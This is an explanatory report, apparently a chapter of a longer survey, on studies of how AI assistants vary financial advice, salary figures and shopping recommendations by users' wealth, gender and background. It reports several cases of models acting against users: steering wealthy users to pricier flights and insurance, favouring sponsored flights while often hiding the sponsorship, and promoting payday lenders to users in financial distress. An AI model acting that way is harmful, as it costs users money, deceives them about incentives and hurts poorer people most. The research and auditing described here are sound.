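Further runs of the simulation each used messages from only one kind of respondent, with the same luck in jobs and markets. Messages from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to 4.1% less wealth at 60, about $46,000, than messages from people who got them all right. The gap was also 4.1% between women's and men's messages, and 5.7% between people who had not used AI for financial advice and people who had.

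The reasons differed by group. GPT-5.2 recommended putting less into stocks in response to messages from women and from people with lower financial literacy. It advised the less financially literate group to save slightly more, but the extra saving did not make up for the lower returns. People without AI experience ended up with less mainly because it advised them to save less.

### What this says about income

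The study does not compare rich and poor respondents, or more and less educated ones, and its method would make it hard to compare rich and poor. The program matched each employed person to messages from people of similar age and income, and replaced the sums of money in those messages. This helps make the simulation realistic, but it removes much of what would distinguish a poor person's request from a rich person's.

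The messages were similar in length. Respondents with incomes under $50,000 a year wrote an average of 96.9 words across the three messages, and those with incomes over $100,000 wrote 93.4. The higher-income group mentioned dollar amounts a little more often, in 50.8% of cases compared with 44.5%, which gave the model slightly more information.

The closest result to a test of class concerns financial hardship. Among simulated people with similar income and wealth, words such as "struggle", "tight" or "paycheck to paycheck" in a message led GPT-5.2 to recommend that people save about 10 percentage points less of their income. For someone who takes home $60,000 a year, that is about $6,000 less in savings each year.

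Choukhmane and colleagues see this as a sensible response to people who need their cash now. It often is, since someone behind on the rent should pay that before building up savings. But the people in this comparison had similar finances and differed only in their messages, so the model may also have taken a worried tone as a sign that someone had little money. Hardship words also tend to appear alongside other details that could affect the advice, and the researchers could control only for those covered by their list of topics.

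### Separating what people write from how the model treats them

When a woman and a man get different advice, the cause may be that they asked for different things, or that the model treats women and men differently. Choukhmane and colleagues call these demand and supply. To separate them, they took the 83% of respondents whose messages did not reveal their gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then estimated

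*Y* = *β*₁*A* + *β*₂*L* + *δ* + *ε*.

Here *Y* is the change GPT-5.2 recommends in the share of a person's wealth held in diversified stock funds. *A* is 1 if a woman wrote the messages and 0 if a man did, and *L* is 1 if the added label says "woman" and 0 if it says "man". The term *δ* accounts for differences in age, income and employment, and *ε* is what remains unexplained. Because the label is assigned at random, *β*₂ measures the effect of the label alone, while *β*₁ measures the effect of differences in what women and men write.

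The estimates were −0.96 percentage points for the writer's messages and −0.54 for the label, so about two thirds of the 1.50-point gap comes from the messages and one third from the model's response to the label. On savings of $100,000, the label accounts for $540 less in stock funds. This split applies to one year's recommendation, and the researchers did not divide the gap in wealth at age 60 this way.

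No individual would notice a gap of that size, because the recommended share in stocks typically varied with a standard deviation of 6.5 points when the researchers sent the same messages five times. Over many years, this chance variation averages out but a consistent tilt remains.

Adding "I am Black", "I am Asian" or "I am White" made almost no difference. The estimated effect of the Black label relative to the White one was 0.03 points, well within the margin of error. What people wrote did matter, and messages by Black respondents led to slightly more in stocks than messages by White respondents. Choukhmane and colleagues acknowledge that subtler signs of race, such as names or dialect, could still have an effect.

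A similar experiment on class would be harder to interpret, because "I am poor" is also relevant to how much someone should save. An auditor could reduce this problem by giving the same income, savings and expenses in every message and varying only a detail that signals class background, such as whether the user's parents went to university.

### When the user states an income

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) measures the effect of income when the model also has the client's attitude to risk, goal and time horizon. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each assessed 1,000 invented investors five times, choosing a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks and the rest in bonds.

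All three models based their portfolio recommendations mainly on risk tolerance and time horizon, but income also affected them. Compared with an otherwise identical client earning $50,000 a year, a client earning $300,000 had 10 times the odds of getting a riskier portfolio from GPT and 2.84 times the odds from Claude, with Gemini in between. For example, if the lower-income client had a 10% chance of getting a riskier portfolio, the higher-income client would have a 53% chance with GPT and a 24% chance with Claude.

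The paper treats income as a legitimate influence on a portfolio because it determines how much a client can contribute. A high earner can also replace losses out of pay, while someone on $50,000 may have to sell investments at a bad moment. But a cautious portfolio tends to grow more slowly. Choukhmane and colleagues assume average annual returns above inflation of 2% on bonds and 8.4% on stocks. At those rates, ignoring ups and downs along the way, $10,000 grows over 30 years to about $32,000 in the portfolio with 30% in stocks and $55,000 in the one with 60%. A poorer client who can leave the money alone for 30 years would therefore give up a lot of expected growth if their portfolio were chosen on the assumption that they can't.

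Claude was also more cautious with gig and contract workers than with salaried staff. Its odds of recommending a riskier portfolio were 0.64 times as high for them. The other two models showed no detectable difference. Irregular work is a better reason for caution than low social standing, since it affects how soon someone might need the money.

These results fit the finding that guessed class hardly changes investment advice. Here, a form stated the client's income alongside their goals. Real users rarely give such complete information, and the researchers warn that other cues may have more influence when the financial facts are missing.

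### When wealth should change the advice

Emergency savings are a case where it should, at least in dollars. A common rule, which GPT-5.2 also used in the simulation, is to keep enough for three to six months of essential expenses. The target is

*F* = *m* × *E*,

where *E* is essential spending per month and *m* is the number of months the money should last. If Robin needs $1,500 a month and Jo needs $4,000, three months' cover comes to $4,500 for Robin and $12,000 for Jo. Giving them the same figure would be a mistake.

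But poverty can lower *E*, because Robin spends less, and raise *m*, because Robin's work may be less secure. With six months' cover, Robin's target becomes $9,000. An assistant can't work out from Robin's apparent poverty alone whether the right figure is nearer $4,500 or $9,000. It also needs information about Robin's debts and how much Robin can afford to set aside.

A University of Georgia study shows how a chatbot might infer *m* from a person's group. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) reports that the researchers asked seven chatbots how much a 30-year-old with a $100,000 income, an unemployed spouse and two children should hold in emergency savings, varying only the person's race and gender. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger funds for women and African Americans, while Claude recommended $37,500 for everyone. Swarn Chatterjee, one of the researchers,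 suggests that a model may predict that a man from a minority will take longer to find a new job.

The study did not vary income, so it is only indirect evidence about class. An assistant could easily apply the same reasoning to class, since people in low-paid work often have less secure jobs. It would then tell the people with the least spare money to save for longer based on a group average, when asking about their contract would lead to a better answer.

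A user's wealth should not change the salary an assistant suggests they ask for. Two people with the same experience applying for the same job in the same city have the same case for a given salary, whether they grew up near Aspen or work double shifts. Their savings could reasonably affect tactics, because turning down an offer is safer for someone who can go months without pay. An assistant could explain that without suggesting a lower salary.

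If the $2,500 (2%) difference in Gemini's salary advice were real, both users asked for and got the suggested salary, and each received a 3% raise every year, the poorer user would earn about $29,000 less over ten years. That is a good reason to repeat the test with enough runs to tell a gap that small from chance.

### Asking instead of guessing

Even a direct answer from the user can be unreliable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how willing they were to take financial risks. 41% changed their answer. The researchers gave seven models the finances of 800 of these households, once with each answer, and changed nothing else. For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Sending the same prompt twice moved it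 by at most 4.2 points on average.

Less wealthy clients saw larger swings, but the difference shrank when Bakshi and colleagues compared people of similar age. The larger problem is that the models took a single answer as exact. A statistical formula for unreliable measurements gives the weight λ that an adviser should put on the part of the answer that the client's other details don't predict:

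λ = (*ρ* − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²).

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two answers, 0.47, and *R*² is the share of the variation in answers that age, income and the other facts explain, 0.21. The result is 0.26 / 0.79, or about 0.33, so if a client's answer moves up one level, the adviser's estimate of the client's attitude should move up by only about a third of a level. An assistant that infers a user's class from a remark about a bus should treat that inference at least as cautiously as an answer to a direct question.

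Telling the models that the answer was unreliable made some of them more consistent, but it also moved their advice for cautious clients towards a standard portfolio. For clients unwilling to take any risk, they recommended 22% in stocks instead of 4%.

Having the model ask the client a clarifying question before giving advice worked better in a scripted test. When the client corrected the earlier answer, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. The advice still changed when the client confirmed that their attitude to risk had really changed. Real clients may answer less clearly than scripted ones. But people can describe their essential spending, savings and job security more easily than their attitude to risk, so an assistant that needs these facts to set a savings target has little reason to guess them from someone's class.

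## Experiments on shopping agents and the price of what they recommend

When an assistant helps someone shop, its guess about their wealth can change what they pay. Sellers have long had two ways to get more money from customers who seem better off. Price discrimination means charging people different prices for the same product, and regulators have begun to examine how online sellers do it. Price steering means showing some people more expensive products, or listing those products first, without changing any product's price from person to person. An assistant that recommends flights from a fixed list can only do price steering, because it doesn't set the fares.

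Travel websites were steering customers long before AI assistants did any shopping. In *On Orbitz, Mac Users Steered to Pricier Hotels* (2012), Mattioli reported that Orbitz had begun showing Mac users different, and sometimes more expensive, options after finding that they spent up to 30% more a night on hotels. Orbitz executives said that the same room cost Mac and Windows users the same and that anyone could sort the list by price, according to CBS News' *Orbitz steers Mac users to pricier hotels*. However, Justia Verdict's *The Orbitz Controversy* (2012) quotes company figures showing that 25% of customers booked the first hotel on the list and half booked one of the first five. In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), Hannak and colleagues tested 16 shopping and travel sites with the accounts of more than 300 real users and found personalised prices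 or search results on nine of them.

Orbitz guessed from the make of a user's computer, but a shopping agent, which searches a catalogue and picks products for the user, may be able to read the user's tax return.

### One request from 32 users

Priyanshu and colleagues ran 325,000 trials to see what agents do with that kind of access. They built three catalogues of 200 options each. One listed flights from Denver to Chicago, at $91 to $883, and another listed health insurance for one person in Colorado, at $85 to $1,350 a month. The third listed PhD programmes in computer science, with net costs from $61,000 a year to minus $20,000, a negative cost meaning that the programme pays the student.

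They then invented 32 users, all named Alex. Each Alex was either wealthy or in financial trouble, and either a senior professional or an hourly or entry-level worker. The users also differed in whether they had a chronic illness, whether their lives had recently been disrupted, and whether they lived in a rich or a poor neighbourhood. The 32 users covered every combination of these five attributes, so each of the 16 wealthy users had a counterpart in financial trouble who matched them on the other four.

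In each trial, the user gave a neutral reason for shopping, such as "I want to compare what's available", and made one of four requests. For flights, the user asked for any flight ("Find me a flight"), the cheapest one, the most comfortable one, or one under $200. The agent searched the catalogue and returned five options. In the main condition, it could also choose to look up individual attributes of the user with a profile tool. Every model except Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in at least 87% of trials.

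The outcome is the price gap. For each user, the researchers averaged the prices of everything the agent recommended. With *w*ᵢ as the average for the wealthy user in pair *i* and *p*ᵢ as the average for the poor one, the gap is

*G* = (1/16) Σ (*w*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the 16 pairs. To check whether a gap could be chance, they used the fact that if wealth made no difference, either member of a pair would be equally likely to get the more expensive recommendations. They flipped the signs of the 16 differences in every possible combination, 65,536 in all, and checked how often the result was as extreme as the real gap.

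The table shows the gaps in the main condition. A dash means that the model made up so many catalogue items that fewer than half of its trials were usable.

| Model | Flights ($) | Insurance ($ a month) | PhD programmes ($ a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 198 | 284 | 3,467 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 176 | 151 | 2,406 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 141 | 158 | 2,322 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 177 | 217 | – |
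| Gemini 3 Flash | 145 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 112 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 122 | 763 |
| GPT-5 | 107 | 191 | 1,061 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74 | 124 | 2,647 |
| GPT-5-nano | 13 | 56 | 1,622 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 141 | 133 | 3,827 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 138 | 195 | 2,872 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 14 | 17 | −2,056 |

Eight of the thirteen models recommended significantly more expensive options to wealthy users in every domain where they produced usable results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps on flights and insurance, and its insurance gap comes to $3,408 over a year. Larger models did not steer less than smaller ones, and the flight gap grew with model size across the three GPT-5 models. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5 and had a somewhat smaller gap, so the gap doesn't simply grow with capability.

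The more expensive recommendations generally came with benefits. The agents recommended more direct flights, better cabins, premium airlines and higher-ranked universities to wealthy users, along with insurance that had lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts paying). They recommended the cheapest flights and fully funded PhD places to poor users. Some wealthy users may be glad of the better cabin, which is part of why people disagree about whether tailoring is wrong.

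### Whether the rich pay more or the poor pay less

Priyanshu and colleagues compared each group with a baseline in which the agent knew nothing about the user. On average, access to personal information raised the price of recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor users. The increase for wealthy users made up about 62% of the resulting $136 gap between the groups. For insurance, the price rose by $172 for wealthy users and fell by $14 for poor users, so the increase made up 92% of the gap.

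A few very expensive options could distort averages in dollars, so the researchers repeated the comparison using each option's price rank in the catalogue. The imbalance grew to about 70% for flights and 96% for insurance. When users expressed no preference about price, recommendations rose by 36 percentile points for wealthy users and fell by 2.4 for poor users, a drop that could be due to chance. For PhD programmes, however, recommendations moved further for poor users than for wealthy ones.

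One possible reason for the imbalance is that an agent with no information already picks fairly cheap options, which leaves little room to go lower. The baseline is also small, with about 200 trials per domain. Half of the poor users had a chronic illness, and a plan with low premiums can cost an ill person more overall. If a plan costs $150 less a month but has a deductible $4,000 higher, a patient who pays the full deductible saves $1,800 a year in premiums but ends up $2,200 worse off. The insurance result is mildly reassuring about this risk, because agents that knew users' finances did not push poor users far towards such plans, though they didn't steer them away either.

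### Asking for the cheapest flight

When users ask for the cheapest flight, a presumed preference for better cabins can't justify recommending more expensive flights to wealthy users. Even then, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was far smaller for GPT-5 ($21) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($20). These are averages over the five flights in each answer, so a wealthy user may still have seen a cheap one. In one trial, the agent recommended a $601 business-class ticket when a $91 economy ticket was available.

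For most models, the word "cheapest" removed a lot of the steering. The gaps in the table average all four kinds of request, so they understate the gap when the user doesn't ask for a low price. Claude Opus 4.8's average gap on flights is $198. If its gap was $20 for "cheapest" and close to zero under the price cap, the plain and "most comfortable" requests would have averaged about (4 × 198 − 20) / 2 = $386. The same arithmetic gives roughly $200 for GPT-5. These estimates assume that the figures for each request come from the same condition as the table.

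The $200 price cap reduced the gap even more, partly because it limits how large the gap can be. The cheapest flight cost $91, so an agent that obeys the cap cannot produce a gap of more than $109, whatever it infers about the user. Some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap remained under the cap. Asking for the most comfortable flight raised prices for both groups and left a gap between them.

### Reading the user's email

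In other trials, the agent had no profile, only an inbox of ten emails, two for each attribute. The subject lines were the same for everyone. Under "Your Annual Tax Filing", a wealthy user's email mentioned $847,000 in capital gains, and a poor user's mentioned wages of $31,400 and a tax credit for low earners.

When models could read the whole inbox, the gap on flights was on average about a third as large as with the profile tool. Some models steered much more when they could open only two emails. The gap was $248 with two emails and $59 with all ten for Claude Opus 4.8, $175 and $91 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and $68 and $23 for GPT-5. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the other emails dilute the financial ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it opened both financial ones in 97% of trials.

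The experiment's design may have caused the dilution. The emails for the other attributes also contain clues about wealth, such as the closing on a second property or resources for avoiding eviction. Because the researchers balanced the attributes, half of the wealthy users had the emails about eviction, and half of the poor users had the emails about a second home. An agent that read the whole inbox often found contradictory evidence. In most real inboxes, the tax return, the neighbourhood newsletter and the messages from work would suggest the same level of wealth, so reading more of them could strengthen the agent's estimate.

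The gap also depends on how an agent gets the information. When the full profile was already in the prompt, as it might be in a product with memory, GPT-5's gap on flights rose from $107 to $153 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $177 to $249, but Claude Opus 4.8's fell from $198 to $136.

### Hiding one attribute at a time

The researchers hid each attribute in turn, because privacy settings often let people withhold particular facts. When they hid the user's finances, the gap on flights fell to between −$11 and $17 in all thirteen models. The design made this almost inevitable. Each wealthy user had the same job level, health, life events and neighbourhood as a poor counterpart, so with finances hidden the two looked alike to the agent. Hiding finances may work less well outside the experiment, where a senior professional in a rich neighbourhood is usually wealthy and an agent could infer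 this from the remaining details.

The result is more useful as a measure of chance variation. If gaps of up to $17 appear when the agent has no financial information, the flight gaps of $13 for GPT-5-nano and $14 for Qwen3.5-2B are probably noise.

Hiding the user's job while leaving their finances visible tended to increase steering. The gap on flights grew in all thirteen models except GPT-5-mini. On insurance, Claude Opus 4.8's gap rose from $284 to $317 a month and GPT-5.5's from $122 to $171. The paper's text also gives the latter figure as $151, but its results table has $171, which fits the 40% increase reported in the text. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that agents rely more on the remaining signs of wealth when one is missing. Hiding the job also removed a conflicting sign for half of the wealthy users, who held hourly or entry-level jobs.

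### From the test to real shopping

The researchers acknowledge that they measured what agents recommended, not whether users were better or worse off. They used invented users, American catalogues and single requests, with no follow-up questions and no memory built up over months. They also didn't test telling the agents to ignore wealth. The profile tool is another reason for caution, because when a developer gives an agent a tool for looking up someone's finances, the agent may reasonably treat finances as relevant to the task.

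OpenAI objected that the version of ChatGPT in the experiment differed from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). Anthropic and Google did not respond to questions from Bloomberg. OpenAI's objection is fair, because a finished product has its own instructions and search tools, which could reduce or increase steering. But other companies build their own agents on the models that the researchers used, so the results matter beyond ChatGPT.

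The experiment also does not establish that people would buy what the agents suggested. In a laboratory test with real purchases, described in ProMarket, 265 people each had €15 to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon and could keep what they didn't spend. People who relied on conversational AI for advice tended to spend more, even when they didn't get better products. This finding is about shoppers in general, not differences between rich and poor ones, but it suggests that an assistant's recommendations can affect how much people spend.

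### When an airline pays for the recommendation

A travel site may profit from recommending a more expensive ticket if an airline pays it a commission, an incentive the agents in *Et Tu, Brute?* did not have. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a booking assistant, with a system prompt that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain sponsoring airlines. The model then had to choose between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one at about half the price. The user's message hinted at a privileged or disadvantaged background through details such as occupation.

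On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of high-status users and 48.6% of low-status users, but the gap varied widely between models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 62 percentage points higher for high-status users, while Claude 4.5 Opus's was only 2 points higher. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight to most users in both groups, including 80% of low-status users. Gemini 3 Pro recommended it to 74% of high-status users. The paper gives Gemini's rate for low-status users as 27% in one place and 0% in another, but the gap is large either way.

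Having the models reason before answering widened the difference. The rate of sponsored recommendations rose by an average of 17.5 points for high-status users and fell by 9 points for low-status users, though the fall could be due to chance.

A post on the travel blog View from the Wing, *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objects that the models were only following instructions, as a company would want, and that the test is no evidence that live products steer anyone. The post is right about live products. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the ads in ChatGPT as recognisable and separate from its answers. But the objection doesn't explain why the results differed by users' status, because the instruction to favour sponsors was the same for every user.

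Wu and colleagues examined that difference by stating the user's wealth and the site's commission outright. They modelled the probability that an assistant recommends the sponsored flight as

P(sponsored) = σ(*α* − *β*(*c*ₛ − *c*ₙ)/*w* + *γrc*ₛ),

where σ again converts a number into a probability. The prices of the sponsored and cheaper flights are *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. The constant *α* reflects how ready the model is to recommend the sponsor in any case, *β* how much weight it gives to the cost to the user, and *γ* how much it gives to the company's commission. Dividing by *w* makes the same extra cost count for less when the user is rich. An extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000, but less than 0.4% for someone with $200,000.

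Most models responded to the cost to the user, and less consistently to the commission. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Whether the user could afford the ticket evidently affected the model's recommendations more than the commission did. With a 1% commission, it recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of users who had $500 and 93% of those who had $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by no more than 7 percentage points.

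Wealthy users got nothing for the extra money, because the two flights had comparable schedules and differed mainly in price. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, by contrast, a higher fare often came with a better seat. The models also did not reliably spare poor users the more expensive, sponsored flight. They still recommended it 21.4% of the time on average when users had enough money for only the cheaper flight, and 31.5% of the time when users could afford neither.

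In another test, users asked to book a flight on a specific airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway. Gemini 3 Pro did so for 93% of high-status users and 66% of low-status ones. When prompted to reason first, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 Next brought up sponsored flights more often for low-status users than for high-status ones, at 53% against 31% for Llama and 55% against 31% for Qwen. Across all the models, about 65% of the answers that mentioned a sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship.

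Maier and colleagues also repeated the main experiment on ten open-weight models, most of them small. All ten recommended the sponsored flight more often to high-status users. If status made no difference, the chance of all ten showing a gap in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Only three of the gaps, of 21 to 24 percentage points, were statistically significant, because each model had just 100 trials. The overall rates are less certain than the direction of the gap, since three models graded the same answers and produced shares of sponsored recommendations of 47%, 65% and 71%.

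### Payday loans for a user in financial trouble

Payday lenders offer short-term loans at very high cost, mainly to people with poor credit or an urgent bill, and the loans are bad for almost anyone who needs them. Wu and colleagues used a system prompt to tell ten models to promote such lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit", and then had a user in serious financial difficulty ask for advice. Nine of the models recommended the lenders in at least 60% of trials, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1%.

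Maier and colleagues found even higher rates in May 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 of their trials, and Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 E4B did so in all 100 of theirs. The rate was between 93% and 99% for Magistral Small, Granite 4.0 Micro, three Qwen models and gpt-oss-120b. Phi-4-mini had the lowest rate, at 79%.

These figures are probably somewhat too high. The researchers counted any answer containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so an answer that warned the user against payday loans would count as promoting them. They read 30 answers to check, and estimate that such mistakes affect less than 2% of the total. But 30 answers are too few to support that estimate, because even if none of them was a mistake, the true share could plausibly be as high as 10%.

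The test included no wealthy user, so it doesn't measure whether treatment differs by class. The harm would still fall mostly on poor people, because they are the ones who ask an assistant how to get through the month without money.

Users could prevent most sponsored flight recommendations with a short request. Maier and colleagues added one to the user's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten open-weight models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. Most of the effect probably comes from asking for the cheapest flight, although the paper's title credits the table. Without a table, a request to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule cut the rate in the open-weight models to 2.4%. Asking the assistant to act as an independent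 travel adviser cut it only to 20.1%.

The same trick wouldn't protect the user who needs cash. Someone offered a payday loan may have no list of alternatives to compare it with and may not know that a sponsor is involved.

### Which brands an assistant suggests

The flight tests gave every model a short list of options with prices. People also ask open questions such as "What's the best CRM software?" (software for managing customer relationships), and the assistant searches the web and names a few brands. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether those brands depend on who is asking. The researchers put a one-line description of the user before each question. The ten personas included a founder paying for their own start-up, a vice-president of purchasing at a large company, and a British shopper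 looking for value. The 2,000 answers came from GPT-5.4 mini at two levels of reasoning and from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

To compare two sets of brands, *A* and *B*, they used the Jaccard index,

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

which is the number of brands in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two lists of five have three brands in common, the index is 3/7, or 0.43. With two in common, it is 2/8, or 0.25.

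Answers vary even when the same persona repeats a question, so Jack and colleagues measured that variation first. The table shows the average overlap between repeated answers to one persona and between answers to different personas.

| Model | Same persona | Different personas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 0.467 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high reasoning | 0.505 | 0.343 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 0.424 | 0.222 |

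For Claude, changing the persona reduced brand overlap by about as much as going from three shared brands out of five to two. The drop is statistically significant in all three set-ups. It is largest for Claude, but Claude answered only four of the eight questions, and its drop can't be clearly distinguished from that of GPT-5.4 mini with high reasoning.

Between personas, 20% to 29% of the best-known brands changed, compared with 39% of mid-sized brands for Claude and 67% and 75% for the two versions of GPT-5.4 mini. Shoppers are therefore likely to hear about the market leader whoever they are, but the alternatives depend more on how they describe themselves. If the cheaper options in a market tend to be mid-sized brands, an assistant's idea of the user could affect what they spend, though the experiment didn't record prices.

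It also doesn't isolate wealth. The personas differ in country, job and size of company, and a one-person start-up needs different software from a multinational. The users also described themselves openly, which may have prompted the models to tailor their answers. Jack and colleagues work at Unusual, a company that publishes research on how AI assistants recommend brands, and they advise marketers to write separate material for each type of buyer. If companies follow that advice, assistants that search the web will find more pages that match products to types of customer, and the recommendations given to different users could differ more even if the models don't change.

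## Tests with real conversations and observations of live products

The shopping experiments gave each model a user who was clearly either rich or short of money. Other studies use real people's conversations with chatbots. These people also answered a survey about themselves, so researchers know their age, ethnicity or education.

The researchers place one of these conversations before a fixed question, so the model reads it as the earlier part of the same chat. They record the answer, repeat this with thousands of other conversations, and compare the average answers for different groups of users.

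Everyone asks the same final question, but the conversations before it differ in many ways, as real ones do. Suppose Robin has been chatting about bus timetables and Jo about hotels in Zurich, and both then ask what salary to request for the same job. If Jo gets a higher figure, the model may have inferred that Jo is well off, or the hotel prices in the conversation may have raised it. The design shows whether groups get different answers after realistic conversations, but it doesn't identify the cause.

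### Five kinds of question

For *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Kearney, Binns and Gal took their conversations from PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 chats between 1,396 people and 21 language models. The chats average 3.4 turns. In some, people talked about whatever they liked, and in others the organisers asked them to discuss their values or a controversial topic. Kearney and colleagues added questions from five domains and tested two open models, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion).

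| Domain | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 102 | Does a two-day headache need a doctor? |
| Legal information | 100 | Can a landlord in Seattle raise the rent without notice? |
| Government benefits | 100 | Does a veteran's relative qualify for life insurance? |
| Politically charged facts | 132 | Do bans on assault weapons reduce mass shootings? |
| Salary | 100 | What should a software engineer in Seattle ask for? |

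Each model received 534 questions after each of 8,011 chats, for a total of about 4.3 million prompts. The right answers to these questions should not depend on who is asking. A doctor checked this for the medical questions, and the benefits questions state the facts that decide eligibility.

Both models' answers varied with the writer's identity in every domain. Llama's answers to Black and White users differed significantly on slightly under half of the medical questions. In some domains, answers differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. Chance alone would produce significant differences on about 5%.

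Both models recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users than to White users for the same job and qualifications. Llama recommended higher salaries to women than to men. Older users got lower salary recommendations and were less likely to be told to see a doctor. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits, although eligibility didn't depend on gender. On legal questions, the two models tended to favour opposite groups, with a correlation of −0.52 between their biases.

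The differences are much smaller than the share of affected questions suggests. The largest salary difference was just over $400. For yes/no questions, Kearney and colleagues chart the effects in log odds, and judging by the axes, those for ethnicity and gender appear to be mostly below 0.1. An effect of 0.1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 52.5%. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. Answers to ordinary questions would probably change less, because a given change in log odds moves a probability most when it is near 50%.

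Some of the differences between ethnic groups may be due to region. Most of the Black participants in PRISM come from Africa, and the comparison did not adjust for region.

### Probabilities and answers

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* repeats the test with 50 questions from each domain and three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. The researchers used PRISM and 26,521 English conversations by 1,220 people in India and the US from a second collection, the Community Alignment Dataset.

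They too found many significant differences between groups, but they also measured how large these were. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other four domains, the average gap ranged from 0.66 percentage points for legal questions to 2.22 for benefits, which is at most about one question in 50. The largest gap was 4.86 points, about two questions in 50.

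The two studies' results differ less than they seem to, partly because the studies measured different things. On yes/no questions, Kearney and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to "yes". The later study had the model always choose its most likely word and recorded the answer. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 62% after one group's chats and 60% after another's. The first method shows a two-point difference, which will be statistically significant with enough chats, while the second shows no difference because both groups get "yes". If the probabilities were 51% and 49%, the same two-point difference would change the answer from "yes" to "no".

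Neither method quite reproduces what users get, because chat products usually pick words partly at random, according to their probabilities. If the probability of "yes" is 62% for one group and 60% for another, about two more people in every hundred would get "yes" in the first group, a real difference but one too small for anyone to notice in their own conversations.

The two studies roughly agree on salary, where both recorded a number that the model wrote. Salary recommendations differ by a few hundred dollars between real conversations by different groups.

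Individual conversations affected the advice far more than the traits in the survey, which accounted for little of the difference between chats. Average salary recommendations after two different chats could be as much as $20,000 apart, and in the other domains the share of questions with a given answer could differ by 50 percentage points.

### How much a real chat gives away

One reason for the small group differences could be that models can't tell who wrote an ordinary chat. To check, the researchers gave the PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a much more capable open model, and had it choose one option for each of seven attributes. The table compares its accuracy with random guessing and with always choosing the most common group. (The paper reports micro-averaged F1, which equals the percentage of correct guesses when each user gets one label.)

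| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Random guess | Most common group |
|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 33.3 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 25.0 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 25.0 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 33.3 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 33.3 | 59.7 |

Kimi did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of the seven attributes, English proficiency and gender. It did worst on education, the attribute closest to class. Its guesses there were no better than choosing at random among low, middle and high, and it picked "middle" too often.

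Probes did little better. The Harvard probe for class reached an accuracy of 0.97 on conversations written by a language model. On real conversations, the new probes for Gemma and Llama reached a macro-F1 of at most about 40 out of 100 when separating all the groups, and at most about 70 when separating two equally large groups, such as the least and most educated. In PRISM, Gemma's probe for education was no better than simple guessing at separating all the levels.

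These results are good evidence that a short chat on an arbitrary subject reveals little about the user, but weaker evidence about what a model can infer from months of messages. The researchers ran Kimi with its reasoning mode off, and a model that reasons about the clues before answering might do better.

### Luxury, budgets and job searches

To find out what did affect the advice, the researchers described each conversation by its topic, emotions, politeness, readability and length, along with its author's traits. They then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the advice from all these features together. Topic was generally the best predictor.

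In the Community Alignment Dataset, the formula accounted for 77.5% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budget travel or job searches. Users who had discussed luxuries were less likely to be told that they qualified for benefits, while those who had discussed a job search were more likely to be told so.

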